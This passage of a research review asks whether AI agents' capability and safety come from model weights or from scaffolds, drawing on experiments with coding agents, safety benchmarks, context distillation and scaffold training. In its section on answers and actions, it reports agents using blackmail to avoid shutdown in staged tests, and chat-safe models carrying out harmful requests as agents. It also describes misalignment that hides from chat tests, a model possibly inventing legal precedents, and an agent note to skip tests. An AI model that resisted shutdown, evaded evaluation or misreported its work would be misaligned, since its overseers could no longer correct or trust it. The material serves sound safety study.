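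Memory management matters little when the context has plenty of room. With the models' normal context limits, the commercial scaffolds summarised anything in only 2 to 5 per cent of attempts. An experimenter who used short tasks or a very large context would therefore conclude that memory management does nothing, even though it is essential for long tasks in a small context. Zhang and colleagues restrict their thesis to long tasks partly for this reason. Dan and colleagues' runs had room for a million tokens, which may partly explain why their scaffold effects were small.

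### Do stronger models need less help?

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier GAIA questions, excluding faulty attempts, the Claude models fitted this prediction. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively, so Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, depended on the scaffold most.

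A capable model may need no help with easy questions but still benefit from help with hard ones. That explanation is uncertain, however, because of the difference in ReAct's tools, and Dan and colleagues' results are evidence against it. Inkling, their weakest model, varied most between scaffolds even on the hardest tasks. ComtradeBench also fits the original prediction, since the weakest models could not do the job without the code that had been doing it for them. These experiments show no consistent trend that could be used to forecast how much scaffolds will matter for later models.

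Some weaknesses in a model may be hard to make up for with any scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of a successful earlier attempt. In tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as training a model to predict a material's properties, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. In tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. In 68 per cent of the runs analysed across all fields, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered.

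The researchers conclude that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair this and that models need different training. Their evidence supports this version of the repair claim for the two scaffolds they tested, but not for scaffolds in general. For example, they did not try a scaffold that rejected answers until the agent had tested its hypothesis.

### When the pairing matters

Many of these results depend on the particular combination of model and scaffold. Starace's test for an interaction between the two was highly significant (p < 0.0001) however the faulty attempts were treated. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's GAIA results, Gundlach and colleagues found only a 58 per cent chance that two models would keep the same order when both moved to another scaffold, compared with 50 per cent if the orders were unrelated. On CORE-Bench Hard, the models that did best in one scaffold tended to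 do worse in Claude Code. On SciCode, however, the ranking stayed largely the same.

One of Wang and colleagues' experiments shows how such an interaction can arise. Some scaffolds save context space by hiding their tools behind a search function. The model must search for a tool and then run it through a general command. In MH-Lab, the models found the right tool but called it directly by name, and the scaffold rejected the call. This happened to Qwen3.6-35B in 95 of 96 attempts at the calculation tasks. The model used three times as many tokens and ended with the same score.

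The failure comes from the model and the scaffold together. The models call tools by name, which works in most scaffolds, but a model with different habits could have used the hidden tools. The effect can be large in a real product. Turning off tool search in the Hermes scaffold raised Qwen3.6-35B's score on 12 browser tasks from 17 to 50 per cent.

Planning tools also helped some models more than others. Without a plan on display, GPT-OSS-120B gave up on browser tasks sooner, after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5, and its success rate fell by 18 points. Qwen3.6-35B's success rate on the same tasks did not change.

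A model does not necessarily do best in its own maker's scaffold. OpenAI makes both GPT-OSS-120B and Codex, but the model completed none of the browser tasks in Codex and 26 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code. No scaffold was best for every model. The leading scaffold's advantage over the runner-up was statistically clear in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task type, so which scaffold came first may often be a matter of chance.

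### Where the dominance claim holds

The model affects accuracy more than the scaffold does when the models differ clearly in ability and the scaffolds all work, offer similar tools and leave enough room for the task. Dan and colleagues' full grid and Ríos-García and colleagues' experiment both meet these conditions. Across Wang and colleagues' five models, changing the model also moved scores more on average than changing the scaffold did, in each of the four kinds of task. The margin was narrowest for the long patient histories, and the scaffold mattered more there when Wang and colleagues looked at only three of the five models.

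The claim fails for closely matched models on long tasks when one scaffold lacks basic functions such as retries, as in Zhang and colleagues' grid. It also fails on tasks like ComtradeBench when ordinary code makes all the important decisions. These experiments give little reason to believe that it holds for cost. The model affects cost through its price per token and its typical behaviour, but changing only the scaffold has multiplied the tokens used per solved task by as much as 40.

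Averages across models and agent software can also mislead someone trying to improve a particular model's results. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, the model accounted for most of the variation between average scores, yet a team running Inkling in Pi could have gained 7.5 points by moving it to OpenCode. Replacing Inkling with Kimi K3 would have gained 11.9 points in Pi but only 6.1 in OpenCode.

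## Is safe behaviour a property of the weights or of the deployed system?

An agent that reliably finishes its tasks can still help a criminal, flatter its user or do damage along the way. Developers usually test for such behaviour by asking a model questions without a scaffold, then publish the scores as facts about the model. Those scores should hold for every product built on the model if safe behaviour comes mostly from the weights, but if it depends on the whole deployed system, someone has to test each product separately.

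### What the model can't see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at the model alone. They focus mainly on misuse, such as phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful file or web page.

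The text of a phishing email is ordinary. It may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which is not given to the model that writes the email. Developers could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails, including for honest marketers.

The function claim, that the weights fix how a model responds to every context, leads to the same conclusion. If a marketer and a thief type the same words, the contexts are identical, so the model refuses both with the same probability, however its developers trained it. If one such request in a thousand comes from a thief, the model will refuse 999 honest users on average for each thief it refuses, whatever its overall refusal rate.

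A filter outside the model has the same problem if it reads only the words the model reads, so a better safeguard needs other information. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking users' identities or institutions, which are harder to fake than a claim typed into a prompt. Companies can also review an account's full history, perhaps hundreds of requests, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far easier than building safety into the model. Their main recommendation, though, is to put defences where attacks arrive, such as an email scanner that recognises harmful links no matter who wrote the message.

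The phishing argument is weaker for agents because they see more of the job. An agent that builds a fake login page and then writes the email has both in its context, and training might teach it to refuse the combination. A careful criminal could still give the two tasks to separate sessions.

### What each side concedes

Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI policy, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that intervening on the model sometimes makes sense. He grants that they make several important points and that other safety measures belong in the system or its surroundings, but he objects to blanket statements that exclude either level.

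Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed for some of this. They think developers should train models to refuse to produce content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also say their argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and prompt injection, and that aligning models is still useful.

They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model can't tell whether the subject consented. They still think a blanket refusal can be worthwhile there, because users lose much less when a model refuses to produce any nude pictures than when it refuses to write any emails.

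The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. O'Keefe is concerned with where to put a safeguard, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with what anyone can learn by examining a model. Training a model to refuse could prevent a lot of harm even if no test of the model shows how much harm remains.

O'Keefe's view is easiest to defend when the model lacks an ability altogether. The toy model that writes first names can't produce a phishing email in any scaffold, so in that respect its safety is a property of its weights. Developers can aim for something similar in large models. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort methods of limiting a model into three layers: the choice of training data, changes to the weights or internal representations, and filters around the finished model. The first two act on the model itself.

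However, this can make a model less useful for legitimate work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary synthetic biology. A model that could not help with any of them would be of little use to biologists.

### Six models in four configurations

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard measured how much safe behaviour changes when the same model runs in different software, which neither essay does. He borrowed some of his methods from clinical trials. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and removed traces of that software from any answer that a language model would grade.

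He tested one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral in four configurations:

- Direct use, in which the model receives the question and answers it.
- ReAct, a loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt.
- Multi-agent, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer and the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines the results.

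The 2,617 test items came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests whether the model repeats common misconceptions, and a set of opinion questions tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The fourth combines harmful requests with requests that only look harmful, to test whether the model refuses just the harmful ones. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers.

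In direct use, an average of 75.9 per cent of answers were safe by the benchmarks' standards, compared with 75.1 per cent with ReAct and 75.0 per cent with the multi-agent scaffold. Both drops were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. With map-reduce, the rate was 68.6 per cent, 7.3 points lower than in direct use, so about one more answer in every 14 failed.

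The effect of map-reduce varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Safe answers, direct use | Change with map-reduce | Non-sycophantic answers, direct use | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 points | 49.0% | −16.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 34.6% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 42.5% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 32.2% | +1.2 |
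| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 | 11.0% | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | – | – |

Gemini's figures cover only three benchmarks, because Gringras discarded its sycophancy answers after finding that an older version of the model had produced them.

### Lost answer options

Part of the fall with map-reduce occurred because three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the calls that answered the parts of a question hardly ever received the answer options. Gringras traced a sample of 150 questions and found the options in 75 of the inputs to the first step, but in no more than 5 of the inputs to any of the answering calls. The final call did receive the full question and the partial answers.

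He then reran 200 of the items with the options added to every call. Opus had given 189 safe answers in direct use and 157 with map-reduce. With the options restored it gave 186, recovering 91 per cent of the loss. The recovery was 66 per cent for DeepSeek, 63 for Mistral and 40 for GPT-5.2. Llama's score on these items had fallen by 7.5 points and did not recover. The new prompt also told the model to consider the options, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of adding them.

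For most of the models, then, this was largely the same kind of fault as the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning in Claude Code, because in both cases the weights were given an incomplete context. Such a fault is weak evidence about a model's inclinations, but a company that built a product this way would still get the worse answers.

Multiple-choice scores can also be misleading when no scaffold is involved. Gringras tested five of the models on 220 items, both with answer options and as open questions. Without the options, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7 to 53.3 per cent and BBQ scores rose from 94.3 to 99.2 per cent, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.4 to 76.2 per cent. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 with options and Opus without them. Some of these differences may come from the grading, because software scored the multiple-choice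 answers and a language model graded the open ones.

### Why a small share can hide a large effect

In the main experiment, the scaffold accounted for 0.5 per cent of the variance in results and the benchmark for 15.1 per cent. The scaffold's small share does not by itself mean that scaffolds hardly affect safety.

The scaffold accounts for a small share of the variance partly because, as in Dan and colleagues' coding experiment, the total includes the variation between individual passes and fails. The variance of individual results is about 0.194, while the variance of the four configurations' average pass rates is about 0.0009, even though map-reduce makes one more item in every 14 fail.

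Opposite effects also cancel out when results are averaged across models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8, an average change of 1 point. A company that uses only Opus would still see the full 16.8-point drop. In an analysis of variance of those two models in direct use and map-reduce, the model accounts for 56 per cent of the variation, the scaffold for 0.1 per cent and the interaction between the two for 44 per cent.

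Gains and losses on different benchmarks also offset each other in the multi-agent scaffold's average. The scaffold raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent on BBQ questions whose answer is in the passage. A follow-up experiment suggests that warnings about bias made the models reluctant to give an answer even when the passage contained it. When Gringras replaced direct use with a chain of four calls that contained aggressive instructions to check for bias, the share of "unknown" answers to these questions rose from 9.4 to 31.6 per cent. The extra calls alone don't explain the rise, because four calls with minimal instructions changed overall BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model.

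The benchmark's 15.1 per cent share mostly reflects differences in difficulty between tests, so it is not a rival explanation of how products behave. In direct use, models passed about 91 per cent of the BBQ items and 34 per cent of the sycophancy items.

For the dominance claim, the more useful comparison is between models and scaffolds. The published averages for the five models with results on all four benchmarks give these shares:

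| Configurations included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| Without map-reduce | 94% | under 1% | 5% |

The claim holds very well for average scores on these tests when the comparison is limited to direct use, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold. It is much less secure when the comparison includes a scaffold that loses part of the question.

Gringras is careful not to overgeneralize his results. He measured bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, but not deception or help with weapons. His scaffolds were plain versions written for the experiment, and his ReAct agent could not search the web. He also built most of the test software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus from the results, the average loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

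He estimates the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is so wide that he advises against using one number to decide whether to release a model.

Other scaffolds have had larger effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* cites a 750-task test of embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. In that test, the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. Scaffolds can also make agents safer. The paper cites researchers who used an automated search to find scaffolds that did this, and who reported a 79.4 per cent improvement.

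### Do answers predict actions?

Every item in Gringras's experiment is a question or a request for text, even when a scaffold handles it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are poor evidence of what an agent would do. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences, then ask the model how it would act or which action is right. Anyone who draws conclusions about agents from these answers must assume they also hold in real situations and with whatever scaffold the agent uses. The two concentrate on the scaffold and see four differences between answering and acting.

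A questionnaire gives a model different inputs from those it would see as an agent. It might tell the model that a safer version will replace it tomorrow, then ask whether it would secretly copy itself. In one example, an agent in the same position sees a workspace full of lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade, and has to work out that it is the model being replaced. Small changes in a question's wording or layout can also change a model's answer. If it gives two different answers about the same situation, at least one wrongly predicts what it would do.

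An agent also has far more possible actions than a questionnaire, which often lists two or three options and spells out their consequences. An agent with control of a computer makes its own plan out of small steps, each of which may look harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young support this mainly with evidence that tools change what a model can do. On one set of questions about dates and times, a model with tools scored 27.3 per cent, while a similar model without them scored 3.9 per cent.

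A questionnaire usually ends after one reply, while an agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Models become less reliable over long exchanges, partly because earlier mistakes in the context make new ones more likely. People who try to talk a model out of its safety training also succeed more often over many turns.

The last difference is how the model processes a task. A scaffold may prompt it to plan, break the task into parts or consult saved notes. In one experiment, a simple scaffold raised the success rate on a number puzzle from about 7 to 74 per cent. Changing how a model processes a task can also improve safety. Developers have made models safer by training them to reason about written safety rules before they answer.

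Much of this evidence is about ability, and a scaffold that helps a model solve puzzles doesn't necessarily change what the model is inclined to do. The most direct evidence comes from two studies, cited by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, in which models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents, even though nobody had used a trick to get round their training. They also cite staged scenarios in which users asked for nothing harmful, yet agents from all the leading companies used blackmail to avoid being shut down, in up to 96 per cent of cases.

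They describe their evidence as preliminary and the question as open, and they accept that a good questionnaire may be a valid test of a chatbot. The small average effects Gringras found for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold don't refute them, because his agents could do no harm beyond giving a bad answer.

Some researchers propose testing agents in realistic situations where they could misbehave, with precautions against actual damage. To check that such a test works, researchers can run it on models they have deliberately trained to behave badly. If it fails to catch those models, it probably won't catch others.

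### Safety training for chats and for agents

The same objection applies to training. Developers commonly train models to behave well by comparing the short answers they give to short prompts, which is much closer to a questionnaire than to a week of office work.

According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) took a model that had already learned to misbehave and applied standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

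This resembles the emergent misalignment that returned when Dubiński and colleagues gave their retrained models a coding-style prompt. In both cases the bad behaviour came from training, as the origin claim says, and stayed in the weights after further training. A tester who used only ordinary chats would have missed it. For the repair claim, this means that changing the weights is not enough unless the new training affects the contexts in which the fault appears.

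Developers could also train models on agentic tasks, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young welcome. But this training needs much more computing power, and long sequences of actions are harder to judge than short answers. Customers can also connect a model to scaffolds its developer has never seen, so good behaviour in the training scaffold may not carry over to the new ones.

### One model, two products

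Companies now sell products that share weights but differ in what they will do. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use, and additional safeguards stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and only certain US organisations can use it, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

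Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the safeguards in the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which also shared a model. When a user asked Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with biology or hacking, software passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that could not complete the most dangerous tasks.

Suppose a security researcher with access to Mythos 5 and a member of the public using Fable 5 send the same risky request. The researcher may get an answer from the weights that both products share, while the member of the public gets one from Opus 4.8. The shared weights can't explain this difference. Software routed the two requests to different weights, partly because Anthropic had approved only the researcher. The approval scheme gives the system a fact about the user that the model in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument lacks.

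The pair is also a counterexample to the repair claim if "remove" means keeping a behaviour from users. Anthropic can withhold an ability from the public but leave it in the weights for approved customers to use. The protection depends on how well the software recognises risky requests and on who can access the weights without going through that software. The existence of two products doesn't show how often the safeguards fail or send a harmless biology question to the weaker model.

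### When anyone can run the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also chooses its system prompt, scaffold and filters, and can leave the filters out. Safeguards in the developer's service protect only the people who use that service. Only two of the three layers that Siddiqui and colleagues describe come with the download: the choice of training data and the changes to the model itself.

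Even safeguards trained into the weights may not last, because the new owner can train the model further. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research that likens current safety training to a shallow wrapper around dangerous abilities, which further fine-tuning can cheaply restore. The developer of an open model therefore has a stronger reason to keep dangerous abilities out of the weights from the start.

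Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that if most defences have to be outside the model anyway, open and closed release may not differ much in safety. They recommend comparing each risk with what people could already do using existing models and other technology. By that standard, they reported a low additional risk from open models that find software vulnerabilities automatically, and a substantial one from open models that make intimate images of people without their consent. They acknowledge that a closed model's developer can monitor its use and suspend accounts, which nobody can do for weights on someone else's computer.

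Their judgement about software vulnerabilities dates from early 2024. Anthropic has decided to keep some cybersecurity functions from the public, which suggests that it sees a larger risk in its strongest model today.

### Models and systems in European law

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. It treats a model as a component, which becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Companies that supply general-purpose models must document them, and if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, they must also evaluate it and test it against attack. The duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, apply to the whole system.

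The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training its weights took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, regardless of which products use them. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise thresholds of this kind because they don't think policymakers have a meaningful basis for choosing the number. The threshold they mention is ten times higher than the Act's.

For a high-risk system, the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". Gringras notes that it doesn't require anyone to repeat tests of bias, sycophancy or truthfulness in a scaffold, or to run them both with and without answer options. In his results, either change could move a model's score by more than 15 points.

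## Can weights and surrounding code still be told apart?

Weights and code are still easy to tell apart as files, but it is harder to tell which of them produced a behaviour, because developers now train the effects of prompts into weights, train models inside particular scaffolds, and use models to write scaffolds. An experimenter who replaces one and keeps the other may therefore be changing part of what each contributes.

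### From prompt to weights

In context distillation, a developer trains a model to behave as if it had been given a particular prompt, even when the prompt is absent. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. The researchers had been using a prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The prompt improved their models' behaviour, but it took up space in the context and used computing power whenever the model ran.

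Fine-tuning the model on the prompt's text would not have done the same job. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its context expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, but it doesn't expect a new text to begin with 64. They therefore trained the model to match its own prompted probabilities, by minimising this loss:

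L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model, C is the prompt, and X is other text, such as pretraining data. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero only when they agree. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the prompt changes their probabilities from 20 and 80 per cent to 90 and 10. Without the prompt, the original weights have a loss of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Training pushes the loss towards zero. If it reaches zero, the new weights give 90 and 10 per cent without the prompt.

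The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests, but not all. People who chatted with both slightly preferred the prompted ones.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the model learn from its own answers:

1. The student, a copy of the model without the prompt, answers a question.
2. The teacher, usually a frozen copy with the prompt, reads that answer and calculates which tokens it would have favoured at each point.
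3. The training program shifts the student's weights towards the teacher's probabilities and moves on to another question.

Earlier versions trained the student on answers the teacher had written, so it got no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Ye and colleagues tested their method with a long system prompt for judging whether a statement breaks safety standards:

| Model | No prompt | With the prompt | After distillation, no prompt |
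|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 78.1% |

The distilled models beat the prompted ones, so training must have done more than copy the prompt's effect. Practice on similar questions probably helped. The older method did just as well with the smallest model, at 83.3 per cent.

Given these results, the dominance claim depends partly on where a developer keeps an instruction. The smallest Llama scores 39 points higher with its prompt than without it, and the distilled version scores 52 points higher than the original. We would attribute the first gain to the prompt and the second to the weights, although the same instructions produced both. The repair claim also depends on where the instruction is kept. An operator can delete a bad sentence from a prompt in seconds, but once training has put its effect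 into the weights, deleting the sentence no longer removes that effect.

### Training a model to work without its scaffold

Developers can distil a whole scaffold in the same way. Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, used a scaffold that helps a model predict the criminal charge in a legal case. It finds similar past cases and prompts the model for a draft answer. Then it looks up cases for and against the draft and prompts the model to decide again. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce this behaviour with only the case description in its context. They did the same for the task of identifying a chemical reaction's type.

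| Task | Original, alone | Original, in the scaffold | Trained, alone | Trained, in the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal charges (F1, out of 100) | 55.3 | 60.2 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| Chemical reactions (accuracy) | 30.1% | 79.0% | 90.8% | 83.6% |

On the chemistry task, the scaffold raised the score by 49 points before training and lowered it by 7 afterwards, so an experimenter could call it essential or harmful depending on which model they tested. The chemistry result needs some caution, since ordinary reinforcement learning without the scaffold reached 90.0 per cent on that task, compared with only 62.4 per cent on the legal task. Zhao and colleagues also report the best score each method reached at any point in training, which inflates all the results.

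The trained model learned the scaffold's way of arguing but not its library of cases. Late in training, it cited a past case in 97.5 per cent of a sample of its legal reasoning, although its context contained no cases. GPT-4o, which judged the sample, checked whether the model cited a case, not whether the case was real. The model may therefore have learned to invent precedents, even though the scaffold supplied real ones.

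Zhao and colleagues also point out that training can build habits such as planning and checking into a model's weights, but not live access to the outside world.

*Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) describes a version of the method for image generators. A scaffold refines a user's short request into a better prompt, and training then teaches the generator to get the same benefit from the short request alone.

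### Training inside a scaffold

Reinforcement learning can tie a model to the scaffold it was trained in, even if nobody intends it. Training makes successful actions more probable, and these include calling that scaffold's tools by name, in the right format, and stopping at the point the scaffold is designed for.

According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model trained in a single fixed scaffold often learns to solve tasks only under that scaffold's conventions. If the format for tool calls changes, the model makes many more requests that the software can't read. It may also depend on how the scaffold orders earlier messages, or on being told when to reflect, and fail to plan without such cues. KAT-Coder's developers therefore train their coding model in several scaffolds with different formats.

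*OpenForgeRL* (2026) measured how much training in one scaffold helps in others. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking either in ZeroClaw alone or in three scaffolds, using the same tasks and methods, and tested it on everyday assistant work:

| Scaffolds used in training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
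| ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in ZeroClaw raised the model's score there by 13.5 points, but raised its scores in the two unfamiliar scaffolds by only 3.3 and 4.6 points. The gains look more even as percentages of the starting scores, at 42, 29 and 38 per cent. But the model could have learned to do far better in Codex, since its score there was nearly twice as high after training in all three scaffolds as after training in ZeroClaw alone.

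Variety doesn't guarantee an improvement, though. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on attempts from four scaffolds and compared two ways of scoring them. Suppose every attempt at a task succeeds in scaffold A and fails in scaffold B. Comparing attempts only within each scaffold teaches the model nothing from this task, because all the attempts in a scaffold did equally well. Pooling them reinforces the actions taken in A, although A's tools may be the reason for the success.

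Neither method helped much, with average gains of 0.48 and 0.77 points in the four training scaffolds and no clear gain in an unfamiliar one. The choice of scaffold mattered far more, with average success rates ranging from 2.1 per cent in Aider to 9.3 per cent in OpenHands. The scaffold also affected how often the model searched, edited and tested much more than training did. But this is weak evidence against the dominance claim, because all the models were versions of one small model that rarely succeeded.

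Some habits may carry over between scaffolds better than others. *DCAS* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on examples of planning from one scaffold also benefited in scaffolds it had never seen. This fits poorly with the worry that KAT-Coder's developers raised about planning, but both could be true if a model learns to plan from examples of planning and learns to wait for a cue when its scaffold always provides one.

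### Why a shared scaffold can be unfair

Suppose model A trained in scaffold S and scores 60 per cent there and 50 per cent in scaffold T, while model B trained in T and scores 60 per cent there and 50 per cent in S. Both models average 55 per cent, and so do both scaffolds, so the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for all of the variation. A tester who runs both models in S to keep conditions equal will find that A is better by 10 points. Using a third scaffold may not solve this, because its tools may resemble those in S. The effect could be large in practice, since DeepSWE-preview roughly matched Devstral-2 in its own training scaffold but solved only half as many tasks in another.

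It is less clear that leading companies' models depend on their makers' scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues list a score of 58.6 per cent for Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, and 72 to 75 per cent in xAI's own scaffold. The gap might be an effect of training, or xAI's scaffold might be better for any model. Someone would have to run other companies' models in it to find out which. Opus 4.6, however, scored only 58.0 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. That was the lowest score among the ten scaffolds that *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compares for that model. METR also found no significant advantage for commercial scaffolds.

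Vats and Golev argue that tests of coding agents should compare pairs of model and scaffold. This would work well for a customer who will use a model only in its maker's product, and so doesn't need it tested in a neutral scaffold. It would not help a developer choose which weights to put into new software.

### Scaffolds written by models

Lee and colleagues built a system that improves scaffolds automatically while the model's weights stay frozen. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, reads a folder containing the code, scores and full records of every earlier attempt. It then writes a new scaffold, which the system tests. The system adds the results to the folder, and the cycle repeats. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds.

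On three sets of classification problems, GPT-OSS-120B reached 48.6 per cent accuracy with the best scaffold found by search, compared with 40.9 per cent with the best one designed by people. The scaffold found by search also added less than a quarter as much text. Another scaffold, which looks up solved examples for olympiad maths problems, raised the scores of five models by an average of 4.7 points. Four of those models were not used in the search, so a scaffold can help models other than the one it was tuned on.

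Automatic search can also overfit to a benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2, Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, though they checked the code for answers to specific tasks. Their scaffold scored 76.4 per cent with Opus 4.6, against 74.7 for the hand-written one they started from. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by learning from 300 recorded attempts at tasks outside the tests. It compares successes and failures on the same task and turns the differences into checks that run only in certain situations. The resulting agent scored 95.5 per cent on a later version of the benchmark, 5.6 points above the strongest baseline, GPT-6 Astra. That gap measures the scaffold's effect alone only if both agents used the same weights.

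A scaffold's quality now depends on the model that writes it. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a simple agent to improve within a fixed testing budget, then scored the resulting agent on hidden tasks. It measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement, so 0 means no change and 1 means a perfect final score.

An agent that answered questions about documents started with a score of 34 per cent. Two models then wrote code for it, while its weights stayed the same. Claude Opus 5, working in OpenCode, achieved an average gain of 0.63, which implies a final score of about 76 per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra, working in Codex, achieved 0.07, which implies about 39 per cent. An experimenter who looked only at the agent would attribute the 37-point difference to its code, but the code differed largely because the models that wrote it had different weights.

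The writing models also run in scaffolds of their own. Across all the tasks, switching the writing model changed the gain by 0.142 on average, and switching its scaffold changed it by 0.079. These are average differences, not shares of variance, and they don't measure how much the improved agent depends on its own weights. The writing models did better in their makers' scaffolds in 9 of 20 comparisons and in the shared scaffold in the other 11. But on one task, which started from a stub with no working agent, both GPT models did much better in Codex.

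*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains one model with 8 billion weights both to solve tasks and to edit the scaffold in which it solves them, so the scaffold has no separate writer.

Such scaffolds don't fit the origin claim neatly, because no programmer wrote their rules, but the rules are still code that a person can read. Lee and colleagues point out that if a scaffold has memorised the answers to a test, a reader can find them in the code. Memorised answers would be much harder to find in a set of weights. For anyone checking an agent's behaviour, whether the rules are readable may matter more than who wrote them.

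### Notes that shape later behaviour

An agent can also change its future behaviour without editing any code, by writing notes or an instruction file for later sessions. Ye and colleagues tested this with Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a small grid without falling into holes. A model with 1.7 billion weights won 6.3 per cent of its games. It then played practice games and wrote short lessons from them. With the best set of lessons in its context, it won 31.4 per cent. After the researchers distilled those lessons into its weights, it won 38.3 per cent with no notes at all. (They chose the version with the highest test score, so the last figure is probably a little too high.)

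Whether notes help depends on their form. On maths problems, pasting in full records of earlier solutions lowered a larger model's accuracy from 75.1 to 70.5 per cent, while short lessons raised it to 77.4. The same lessons could make smaller models worse, so the effect of notes also depends on the weights. Notes can also be wrong. One of the Frozen Lake lessons describes the holes as walls, which does little harm only because the player should avoid both.

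Notes also let chance have lasting effects. Suppose a coding agent happens to write "skip the slow tests" in its instruction file, which it reads at the start of every session. It could then behave differently for months from a copy with identical weights and scaffold code that didn't write the line. Deleting the line would fix the agent, unless someone had already used its notes for training. A safety tester who starts each run with an empty file would never see the problem.

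### Do newer models need less scaffolding?

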